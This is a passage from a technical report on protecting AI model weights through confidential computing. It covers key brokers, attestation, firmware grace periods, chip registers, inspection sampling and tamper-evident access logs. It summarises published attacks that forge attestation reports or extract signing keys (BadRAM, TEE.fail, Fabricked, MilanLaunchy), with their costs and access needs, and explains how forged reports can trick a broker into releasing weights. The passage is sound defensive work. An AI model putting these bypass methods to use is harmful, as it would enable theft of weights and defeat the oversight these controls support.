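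The design has three parts. The first is the inference service, where a small program in a TEE loads the encrypted weights, obtains the key and runs the model. The program can reach the outside world only through a fixed channel to the host. It contains no secrets of its own, so the developer can let other parties read it, and it is not specific to one model, so it seldom needs to change. The second part is the procedure that encrypts the finished weights before they go into ordinary storage. The third is the environment in which engineers write and build the program for the TEE. An attacker who controls that environment can insert malicious code before anyone computes a reference value, and the attestation will then match that value.

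The paper compares three places to put the key broker.

| Location of the broker | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud operator's own key service | It often has built-in support for attestation | The operator, or an intruder in the developer's cloud account, can change the rules |
| A machine that the developer controls | The operator cannot change the rules | The developer has to build the broker, secure it and check attestations correctly |
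| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, and some TEEs have no lasting storage for the key |

With the location in the first row, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account at Amazon can find the encrypted weights, identify the key that protects them, grant themselves permission to use it, and decrypt the model without attacking any TEE. That location is therefore unsuitable if the operator is a named adversary.

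The second location solves that problem, but it gives a regulator who distrusts the developer little assurance, because the developer runs the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring the third location for SL4 and SL5. Outsiders still have to review the broker's code in that case, because running the broker inside a TEE does not ensure that its rules are good.

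The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt weights. The example broker is used too often for that, but the developer could encrypt its 232 backup files under a separate key and keep that key offline for months at a time. This would also follow the paper's advice not to protect too many copies with one key.

Accelerators complicate the design because the weights have to leave the host processor to reach them. If the accelerator has a TEE, it can obtain the key itself, in which case the host only passes along encrypted data and needs no TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the host can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, so both chips need a TEE. Server 417 uses the second method.

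If the accelerator has no TEE, the developer can attach it to the host's TEE. One method uses processor or hypervisor features to ensure that only the TEE can reach the accelerator. Some of the memory can be write-only, so the host's TEE can put inputs into the accelerator but nobody else can read them back. The other method treats the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. This is simpler, but it gives an attacker a whole operating system and its services to probe for flaws.

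Pattern Labs and Anthropic say attaching an accelerator in this way is "not airtight". The weights cross from the host to the accelerator unencrypted, and the accelerator needs separate measures to isolate its memory and switch off its monitoring features. The paper also excludes the connections between accelerators, which is a serious omission for large models because the eight accelerators in server 417 exchange data constantly.

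### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for protecting weights that leave the developer's premises. Some customers want to run a valuable model on infrastructure they control, such as a cloud that keeps all data within one country. A contract can forbid them to copy the weights, but it gives the developer no technical means of enforcing the ban. "WCM protects the model from the customer," an OPAQUE executive told Help Net Security in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine shows that it meets them.

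The exchange is much like the startup of server 417. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge, and the attestation ties together the challenge, the measurement of the program and a key for the reply. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key for that one launch. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access, which can stop the next key release. But a machine that has already decrypted the weights presumably keeps them until it shuts down or its software deletes them.

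OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let an outsider confirm that the distributed program comes from the published source code, but they do not show that the code is correct.

The public can run a much more limited demonstration, which puts the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process on one computer, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 cases all use made-up certificate authorities, and none checks a GPU's signature. Help Net Security points out that passing all 91 confirms the code's logic, but confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine the developer plans to use.

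A test of the key broker should consist mainly of attempts that ought to fail. The developer could take a working server and change one thing at a time: install old firmware, turn on debugging, swap in an unlisted accelerator, reuse yesterday's challenge, or replace the public key. The broker should refuse to release the key each time. A successful start on an approved machine is less informative, because a broker that checked nothing would also release the key.

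The standard has to withstand a customer who has the machine in their own building, which is the hardest case to defend against. A customer who extracts the signing key from the chip can forge reports with valid signatures. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this and refers to published research on physical attacks.

*Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic acquired OPAQUE in October 2026. OPAQUE's announcement, quoted in *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* (Dumitrescu), lists the Weight Custody Manifest among the projects the company worked on with a wider community. A model developer now owns the company that wrote the standard, so a regulator examining Anthropic would have good reason to want a verifier written by someone else, which an open specification makes possible.

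### Which accelerators support attestation, and what it costs

The main accelerators differ in how much they protect and in who signs the evidence. The table follows the manufacturers' own descriptions.

| Accelerator | Protection on offer | Main gap for a large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper | A TEE and signed reports; encrypted transfers from the host | Links between GPUs carry unencrypted data |
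| Nvidia Blackwell | The same, with encrypted links between GPUs | Protection depends on the host processor's TEE |
| Nvidia Rubin | Protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and their host processors | The performance claims are mostly Nvidia's |
| Google TPU | Google's private AI service runs on TPUs in a protected environment | Google is both the manufacturer and the operator |
| AWS Trainium | Amazon's Nitro System isolates and attests the virtual machine | Amazon is both the manufacturer and the operator |

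The entries for Google and Amazon matter most to a developer that distrusts its cloud operator. On a rented TPU or Trainium server, the evidence about the operator comes from the operator's own hardware, whereas on a rented Nvidia server a different company signs the accelerators' reports. Evidence from the operator's hardware can still expose an intruder or a dishonest technician, but it is weak against an order from the operator's management. An independent review of the design, such as NCC Group's review of Nitro, helps somewhat. A developer should also find out whether the accelerator itself signs a report or whether the evidence covers only the virtual machine around it.

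In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell GPUs because they depend on a TEE in the host processor to isolate memory and verify code. If an attacker breaks into that TEE, the GPU cannot independently refuse the attacker's commands. The GPU's report would still be genuine, since nobody has tampered with the GPU. Blackwell therefore falls short of the draft's rule that each chip controls what its host may read. The draft also calls for accelerators that decrypt weights only inside the chip, encrypt their links to one another and resist physical tampering.

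The draft identifies a further weakness, which it calls composition attacks. Even if an accelerator accepts only approved operations, an attacker might combine several of them to send the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host processor from the set of trusted components and attests the sequence of tasks as well as the code. The other is to merge operations into larger units and verify that no combination of them leaks data. A developer could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its software would become more complicated. New hardware features take years to develop, so developers have to request them long before they need them.

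Performance is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Nvidia says Blackwell's throughput is nearly the same in confidential mode as in normal mode. Independent measurements mostly concern the older H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%, with smaller losses as the inputs and the number of simultaneous requests grew. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), found a loss below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models. Some of them work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, so the study is not fully independent, but the two results agree fairly well.

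If a loss of 4–8% applied to the example, the developer would need between 42 and 87 more servers to do the work its 1,000 servers do now. This estimate is rough because the measurements used models far smaller than 1 TB, and traffic between eight accelerators could increase the loss.

Encryption can slow down starting a server more than running it. On the H100, the host has to encrypt all data it sends to the GPU, and Nvidia measured a limit of roughly 4 GB per second. At that speed, 1 TB takes 250 seconds to load, compared with 20 seconds at 50 GB per second. With three starts a day, each server would lose an extra 11.5 minutes a day, or 0.8% of its time. Sending data to the eight accelerators in parallel could reduce this loss. The lost time seems to cost little compared with training a frontier model, although a developer that runs its fleet near full capacity will notice it.

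### A server with old firmware

One morning server 417 asks for the key, and the verifier finds a problem with one of its accelerators.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Challenge | Correct and two seconds old |
| Signatures and certificates on all nine reports | Valid, none revoked |
| Identity of the nine chips | All in the inventory |
| Inference program | Matches the reference value |
| Firmware on seven accelerators | Version 8, matches the reference value |
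| Firmware on accelerator 3 | Version 7, matches a reference value that the developer withdrew last week |

The developer should keep withdrawn reference values on a separate list, not delete them, so that the verifier can recognise old firmware as a genuine release. An unknown hash would be more alarming because it could belong to a modified program. Birkholz and colleagues note that reference values need not be matched exactly, so the verifier could also check for a minimum version number.

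The explanation may be harmless. A technician might have replaced a broken accelerator with a spare that had been on a shelf since the summer, and entered it in the inventory. But an attacker might also have installed version 7 to exploit a known flaw that version 8 fixes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of the same tactic with old TEE programs, which they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The reports would look the same whether a technician or an attacker was responsible, so the broker cannot base its decision on which is more likely.

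The simplest response is to withhold the key until someone updates the accelerator's firmware. If one server out of 1,000 is affected, the developer loses 0.1% of its capacity for a few hours. Withholding the key should be the default for isolated cases, and the developer should also find out how the old firmware got there.

Refusal is much more disruptive when a manufacturer publishes an urgent update that makes all 1,000 servers outdated. Each server requests a key every eight hours, so refusing outdated servers would shut down the whole service within eight hours. The developer could allow a grace period in which the broker accepts both versions. Suppose it updates 100 servers at the start of each day for ten days. There would be 900 outdated servers on the first day, 800 on the second and none on the tenth, for a total of 4,500 server-days. Over that period, the broker would release keys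 13,500 times to machines with a known flaw.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the flaw. If an attacker needs hours of physical access to each machine, a guarded building may be enough protection for ten days. If an attacker can use the flaw over the network, the developer should shut down the servers that it cannot update quickly. If the flaw exposes the signing key in the chip, updating the firmware may not be enough, because an attacker may already have the key and could use it to forge reports.

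An exception is a narrower permission. It might allow server 417, identified by its nine chips, to start with version 7 for the next 24 hours because an important customer depends on that server. Two people should sign the exception, and it should expire automatically. Staff forget exceptions that have no expiry date, and an attacker who finds one has a machine that the broker will accept despite its flaw.

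In all three cases the developer should record which rule the broker applied along with its decision. Otherwise an auditor will see that server 417 "passed" but not that it did so under an exception. An auditor can also count the releases under grace periods and exceptions. An urgent update would explain 13,500 of them, but a developer with a few hundred every month is probably not enforcing its own standard.

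### After the key is released

Even a perfect attestation describes only what server 417 loaded when it started. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the inference program at 08:05, five minutes after the server receives its key at 08:00. If the flaw is in the code that reads customers' requests, for example, a specially written request could make the program run the attacker's instructions. The program's file would not change and nothing would extend the register, so a report at 08:10 would contain the same measurements as the one at 08:00.

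The attacker could send out 1 TB in 80 seconds over a network link of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB per second) if nothing limited the flow. The server will not be attested again until its next start, almost eight hours later. By then the theft is over, and the restart may also erase any trace of the attack from the server's memory.

More frequent attestation helps against some other problems. If the broker requested new reports from every server every ten minutes, it would detect within that time that someone had restarted an accelerator with different firmware, or that a manufacturer had revoked a certificate. Some operating systems can also extend a register each time they start a new program, so the measurement would change if an attacker launched an additional tool, but not if the attacker stayed inside the memory of a program that was already running.

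The broker cannot take back a key it has released, so it also needs a way to act on a bad result. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer in a protected part of the machine that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of the machine's health. With such a timer, server 417 would lose its readable copy of the weights soon after failing a check. A compromise that leaves the measurements unchanged would still pass, so the developer needs other means to catch it, such as limits on outgoing data.

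## How attestations have been forged, and what restores confidence

All the checks in the previous section assume that only the chip can sign with the chip's key. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke that assumption or bypassed it, sometimes with a few dollars' worth of equipment and sometimes with software alone.

A stolen signing key does more lasting damage than a single compromised server. If an attacker takes over server 417 while it is running, they can copy the weights in its memory, but they lose access when the developer rebuilds the server, and the reports from the other 999 servers are as reliable as before. An attacker who has extracted the signing key of the server's host processor can forge reports on any computer. They can write a report that lists the approved program and the newest firmware, include the broker's challenge and a public key of their own, and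 sign it. Because the certificates are valid, the measurements match the reference values, and the chip is in the inventory, the broker may send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. If the attacker also has a forgotten backup of the encrypted weights, they can then read them. Rebuilding server 417 does not invalidate the signing key, so it may work again when the developer releases its next model.

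The theft also undermines the evidence outsiders rely on. A developer could extract the key from one of its own processors, run the server unprotected and give an auditor a perfect report for every start. Manufacturers could forge reports without extracting a key. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

### The attacks from 2024 to 2026

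Most published attacks target three TEEs in server processors. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In the example, any of them could be the TEE in server 417's host processor.

The 2024 BadRAM attack required less than $10 of equipment, according to researchers quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. They could fake SEV-SNP's attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine that SEV-SNP protected. AMD fixed the flaw with new firmware. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a protected virtual machine can check whether the fix is in place, so a key broker could refuse servers without it.

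Three attacks in 2025 required attaching a device to the machine's memory. Intel acknowledges that two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, can expose SGX's attestation keys. TEE.fail, published that October, extended the threat to TDX and to servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory. Its researchers said they had in some cases extracted attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such devices at under $1,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, but according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack itself takes three minutes.

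TEE.fail also used extracted processor keys to attack Nvidia's confidential mode and ran AI workloads without any TEE protection. This weakens the assurance from the reports of server 417's eight accelerators, which would otherwise seem to make forgery much harder. The developer relies on the program in the host's TEE to confirm that those accelerators belong to the server and to encrypt what it sends them. If the host's report is false, the broker does not know which program is performing those checks and encrypting the data.

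Two attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, both of which SEV-SNP is supposed to guard against. They forged attestation reports and ran a victim's virtual machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting it, so a verifier's check that debugging is off would not have helped. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. The score includes a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues say they could read and write the victim's memory.

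The other software attack targets Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. These chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version so that someone who breaks old firmware cannot sign as if the chip had new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which the chip derives all these keys, which lets an attacker claim any firmware version. The broker caught server 417's outdated accelerator because its report gave the true version, but on a Milan processor the version number is no longer reliable evidence.

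Shen and Qin combined two attacks, which they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. AMD published a notice about MilanLaunchy but told them that BadFuse probably required no action, because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's explanation is accurate, but verifiers should not be reassured by it, because an attacker who controls a machine can install the old, flawed firmware. The safest response is probably to exclude Milan processors from the attested perimeter.

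| Attack | Affected products | Access and equipment | Manufacturer's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to the memory modules; under $10 | AMD released firmware fixes and recommended memory modules that resist the attack |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access; a device that its authors call low-cost | Intel and AMD called such attacks out of scope |
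| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical access and a device on the memory | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; indirectly Nvidia's confidential mode | Physical access and control of the kernel; under $1,000 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged it |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on some Zen 5 processors | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware; no equipment | AMD released or planned firmware fixes |
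| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan processors | Control of the host's software and firmware; no equipment | AMD issued a notice on MilanLaunchy and saw no need to act on BadFuse |

Researchers found all of these and reported them to the manufacturers, so the list shows what a capable attacker could do, but not how often anyone has done it.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD responded similarly to the physical attacks of 2025. Intel says that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against attackers with physical capabilities, and that it does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the newer processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no mitigations because the reported attack falls outside the published threat model. Cybersecurity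 Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail and that AMD planned no mitigations for it.

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) says the technology assumes that the customer trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. It argues that the recent attacks confirm that excluding physical attacks was right. Sellers of protected AI services accept the same limit. For example, the AI company Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted inference service lists attacks that need deep physical access among the remaining risks.

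This position is reasonable for the customers these products were designed for. A company that rents servers from a large cloud operator mainly fears intruders and dishonest administrators who work remotely. The operator has guards and locked cages, and Rezabek and colleagues argue that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

Manufacturers assume that the host behaves well, but that assumption fails when the party being checked owns the building or the hardware. A developer with its own data centre can give its technicians as much time with a server as they need. So can a customer who runs someone else's model on its own premises under the Weight Custody Manifest. A regulator wants the evidence to establish that the host behaves well, so it cannot assume this in advance. The price of the equipment, under $1,000, is also no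 deterrent when the weights may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Gloria Z considers this kind of key extraction relatively easy in the context of a treaty between states.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A verifier can also be wrong about a machine even when every chip is intact and every report is genuine. Suppose a regulator connects to the developer's service and asks for an attestation. The machine that answers has no TEE, but it forwards the challenge to server 417 and passes back the reply. The regulator receives a fresh report with valid signatures, which shows that a properly configured server exists somewhere but provides no information about the machine that answered.

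The key broker largely avoids this problem because only server 417's TEE can decrypt its reply. A regulator that only collects reports sends no secret, so it needs another way to link the report to the machine. It can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE and check that the report contains a hash of that connection's key.

Protocols for such connections have also had flaws. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes "diversion", in which someone redirects a connection to a different machine running identical software, and the measurements do not reveal the switch. Even without a relay, a report covers only one protected environment. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware with a different model or no monitoring, and the first machine's report would not reveal it.

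Attestation reports also leave out location. They identify the chip, its firmware and its software. If someone moved server 417 to a rented garage overnight and started it there, its nine chips would still be in the inventory and its software would still match. Location matters mainly because the chips cannot withstand physical attacks, so the verifier needs to know who can touch the machine.

### Revoking keys and updating firmware

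When a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. TEE.fail came with a public bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject the bot's reports, and asked everyone who checks attestations to download the new list. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would still accept the forgeries because it used an old copy of the list. A developer's own verifier could also be using an old copy, so the developer should test it with a report from a revoked chip.

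Revocation works only if somebody knows which key is stolen, and a thief would not advertise it as the researchers did. Comparing records of key releases with records of restarts might expose a thief's forged request, but it gives a regulator little protection against a dishonest developer that keeps both sets of records.

After confirming that a chip's key was stolen, the developer also has to treat every report from that chip as doubtful from the last date on which it can show the key was safe. If the broker released a decryption key because of a forged report, replacing that decryption key protects new copies of the weights but not any copy the thief has already decrypted.

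Firmware updates can fix some flaws completely, including BadRAM. Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But a full fix for the 2025 memory attacks would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for those changes. Intel's older consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it partly because of performance. New firmware also cannot help once an attacker has copied the root secret from a Milan processor.

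### Registers of known chips

Until better hardware arrives, a verifier can restrict its trust to chips in well-guarded buildings. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with a register of certified chips. The organisation that manages a machine reads the processor's unique identifier from data signed by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate for that identifier. A verifier carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the certificate covers the chip named in the attestation report.

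This check makes most stolen keys useless, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to one chip. If a thief buys a processor, extracts its key and forges a report, the report will fail the comparison unless that processor is on the register. The organisation can also remove a chip from the register at once, without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke it. In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about five milliseconds, which would total 15 seconds a day over the example's 3,000 starts.

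AMD and Intel have their own versions. AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key that identifies the provider, but the scheme covers only SEV-SNP and seems to be closed to other organisations. According to Shen and Qin, AMD delivers the signing key through a channel that depends on the chip's own key, so the signing key is no more secure than the chip. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to any owner but covers only SGX and TDX. Neither version covers accelerators, nor does TEE Anchor.

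The register is only as reliable as the security of the buildings and the supply chain. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Someone could also have copied a chip's key before the developer bought the chip. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant data when the machine goes into service, which Intel's SGX allows. Who signs the register also matters. If the developer signs it, a regulator who suspects the developer has gained only another statement from the developer.

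### Proof of location

Rezabek and colleagues propose that the data centre's owner should confirm where a machine is. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module on the host. The manufacturer vouches for the processor, and the data centre's owner vouches for the module. The verifier compares overlapping measurements in the two reports to check that both describe the same physical machine. Without that step, an attacker could combine a report from a machine in a garage with proof of location from one in a data centre.

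The prototype uses Intel TDX on Google's cloud. SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements that the design needs. Sakurai criticises the design's reliance on Trusted Platform Modules, which have had their own flaws, and the delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds for their reports. The delay is trivial for a server that starts three times a day, but the modules give attackers another target.

A more basic limitation is that Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party. This assumption suits a developer that rents from Google and wants to convince its own customers. Their approach would not have settled the dispute about Anthropic's cloud providers, because Habryka's hypothetical thief was an executive at the provider. The evidence is also weak when the developer owns the data centre.

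The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, takes an approach better suited to parties that distrust one another. Several independent organisations jointly keep a signed register of chips and their physical locations. Before a machine is added, members may have to see it in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve the entry. Sakurai regards this as costly, but the cost of sending witnesses to one building seems modest for weights that a state might try to steal. However, a witness can confirm only where the machine was on the day of the visit.

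### Enclosures, seals and a second manufacturer

Witnesses cannot stay beside 1,000 servers, so the machines need protection or a record of interference between visits. A tamper-responding enclosure erases the keys inside it when its sensors detect someone opening or drilling into it. Banks use small modules of this kind to protect payment keys. Building an enclosure around a server with eight accelerators is harder because of the heat, the cables and the frequent repairs, and a false alarm would shut the server down.

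A seal is cheaper but does not stop anyone from opening the case. It shows the next inspector that someone has opened it, provided the attacker cannot copy or repair the seal. If 5% of the example's 8,000 accelerators needed replacing in a year, technicians could break up to 400 seals for legitimate repairs. Someone the relying party trusts would have to witness each repair or inspect the server before resealing it. A seal also leaves in place any device that the inspector overlooked before attaching it.

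Requiring evidence from two manufacturers can reduce dependence on either one. If a verifier needs valid reports from both an AMD processor and an Nvidia accelerator, a secret agreement with one company should not be enough to forge both. Gloria Z adds that relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

A second manufacturer adds less protection than it appears to, however. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so an attacker with physical access could defeat either brand by similar means. The TEE.fail researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation with keys from the host processor. A second manufacturer helps only if its chip checks the machine independently and can refuse to work. The verifier can also introduce a dependency. Cohere's service can run on Intel's TDX and uses an Intel service to check the reports. When it runs on TDX, Intel supplies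 both the chip and the service that checks its reports.

### Inspecting a random sample

A physical inspection does not depend on the chip's signature. An inspector can open a server, look for added devices, examine the seals and compare the chips' identifiers with the register. Opening all 1,000 servers would be slow and disruptive, so the inspector chooses some at random.

Suppose that the owner has altered 10 of the 1,000 servers and the inspector examines 50. The chance of finding at least one altered server is:

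$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{990}{50}}{\binom{1000}{50}} \approx 0.40$$

If ten of 1,000 servers have been altered and an inspector opens 50 at random, the inspector would miss all ten about 60% of the time. That probability is the number of ways to choose 50 servers from the 990 unaltered ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 50 from all 1,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server in one visit, the inspector would have to open about 260.

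Repeating the inspection is more practical. If the inspector draws a new sample of 50 each month and the same ten servers stay altered, the chance of finding at least one within a year is about 99.8%. If only one server is altered, the chance falls to 5% per visit and 46% over the year. One altered server is enough for someone to steal the weights, so sampling is much better at exposing an owner who routinely runs the fleet unprotected than at catching a single theft.

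These figures assume that the inspector recognises every alteration and that the owner cannot reverse any before the inspector arrives. An attacker who can attach a device and extract a key within minutes can presumably remove the device soon afterwards, and an unsealed server may then look normal even though its key has been stolen. Seals make random inspections much more useful because a broken seal remains broken until the next visit. The inspector should announce the chosen servers only on arrival and prevent anyone from touching them until the inspection is over. The sample also has to come from a complete list, so the inspector should walk through the building and count the machines before selecting it.

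## Keeping an access log that cannot be altered or bypassed unnoticed

Attestation reports and physical inspections describe the developer's machines. To find out who has had access to the weights, a relying party also needs a record of the key broker's decisions. Anyone who steals the weights has a reason to alter that record.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruder created false certificates, and an attacker used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, the intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates and had full administrative rights on them. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers,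 and Fox-IT found evidence that the logs had been tampered with.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because it also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Suspicious log entries supported only tentative conclusions, and their absence proved nothing. The signing keys were in a separate hardware module that staff activated with smartcards. A record of when staff had used the cards might have ruled out some of the possible abuse, but DigiNotar could not supply one. The industry's rules required the company to revoke every certificate from the affected systems. The attack led to DigiNotar's bankruptcy, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

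If a developer's key broker kept its log on its own disk, the developer could not show a regulator after an intrusion that nobody had taken the decryption key. The broker should therefore send each entry to a separate machine with different administrators, where it has permission to add entries but not to change or delete them. This protects old entries from someone who breaks into the broker. The log machine's administrators could still rewrite them, so outsiders also need a way to detect changes.

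### What one entry should contain

An auditor should be able to reconstruct a decision from its log entry without relying on the memory of the people who made it. The table shows an entry for a morning when server 417 starts with old firmware under a 24-hour exception.

| Field | Content | Form in the shared log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 08:00:02 on 7 October | Readable |
| Requester | The identifiers of the server's nine chips | Hidden |
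| Approvers | The two people who signed the exception | Hidden |
| Weight version | A hash that covers all the model's files | Hidden |
| Machine measurement | A hash of the nine attestation reports | Readable |
| Purpose | Inference for customers | Readable |
| Result | Key released under an exception | Readable |

A hash identifies the weight version in a log entry more reliably than a name such as "final model", which someone can give to a different file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends hashing each of a model's files, listing the hashes in a signed manifest and, if useful, computing a single hash for the whole list. That single hash is short enough to include in the log entry and identifies the exact weights.

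Approvals should have their own log entries. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording each approval or waiver as an event with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. The entry for server 417 can then point to the entry for its exception, and an auditor can check that the approval came first and had not expired. The developer should also log refusals and every change to the broker's rules. Otherwise an insider could add a machine to the approved list, collect the key and remove the machine, leaving only a normal-looking entry.

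The broker has to store the entry before it sends the key. If it sends the key first, a crash before the entry is written leaves no record of the release. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the disk slows logging on an ordinary Apple computer. The computer logged about 27,000 signed records per second without waiting for them to reach the disk, and about 240 per second when it waited for each one, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. That slowdown would be serious for a system that logs every user's prompt, but it hardly matters for the example broker, which could store the entries for all 1,000 servers restarting at once in just over four seconds. A broker that cannot store an entry should withhold the key. If the broker crashes after storing the entry but before sending the key, the log will contain a release that never happened,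 which the developer can explain by adding a second entry.

Some fields are sensitive. The names of approvers would help an attacker choose whom to bribe, and chip identifiers could show how a developer distributes its models. Publishing a hash of the name instead of the name itself does not solve this. Beshane points out that hashing does not hide a field with few possible values: if the developer has 5,000 employees, anyone with a staff list can hash all 5,000 names in well under a second and look for a match. The developer should add a random number before hashing, which produces what cryptographers call a commitment:

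$$c = H(r \parallel x)$$

Here *x* is the field, *r* is a secret 32-byte random number, and *c* is the value recorded in the log. Nobody can guess *r*, so *c* reveals nothing useful about *x*. When an auditor asks who approved the exception, the developer hands over *r* and *x*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The developer cannot substitute a different name, because it would have to find another pair with the same hash. Each field in each entry needs its own random number, so revealing one field does not expose others.

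A developer could still destroy *r*, which would make the field unreadable even though the log would pass every check. An auditor should therefore treat a commitment that the developer cannot open as seriously as a missing entry. Entry times also remain visible, and a competitor could use them to estimate the fleet's size, so a developer may prefer to give the log only to auditors and witnesses.

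### From linked timestamps to history trees

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a way to make such a record hard to backdate. They wanted to prove when a document had existed without trusting the service that stamped the date on it. In their scheme, each timestamp includes a hash of the one before. A log can do the same by hashing each new entry together with the previous hash, as server 417's register does with measurements.

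If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a computer can recalculate a million hashes in about a second, so a keeper who controls the whole chain can alter entry 500 and produce a new, valid chain. An auditor can detect the change only if somebody else kept one of the original later hashes. The keeper can also cut off the last hundred entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor can replay such a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but this holds only if the auditor got the latest hash from elsewhere. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) is more careful, stating that its bound on undetected tampering holds only if somebody preserves and exports the log's hashes.

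In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a different threat, an attacker who takes over the logging machine after it has been logging correctly for some time. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. A trusted party has a copy of the first key and can recompute all the others. An attacker who seizes the machine at noon finds only the noon key. They cannot reverse the hash to recover the morning's keys, so they cannot forge the morning's entries, but they can write whatever they like from noon onwards. At DigiNotar, this scheme would have protected the entries written before the intruder gained control, which might have helped Fox-IT date the intrusion. It would not have protected the entries from the days when the intruder was issuing certificates.

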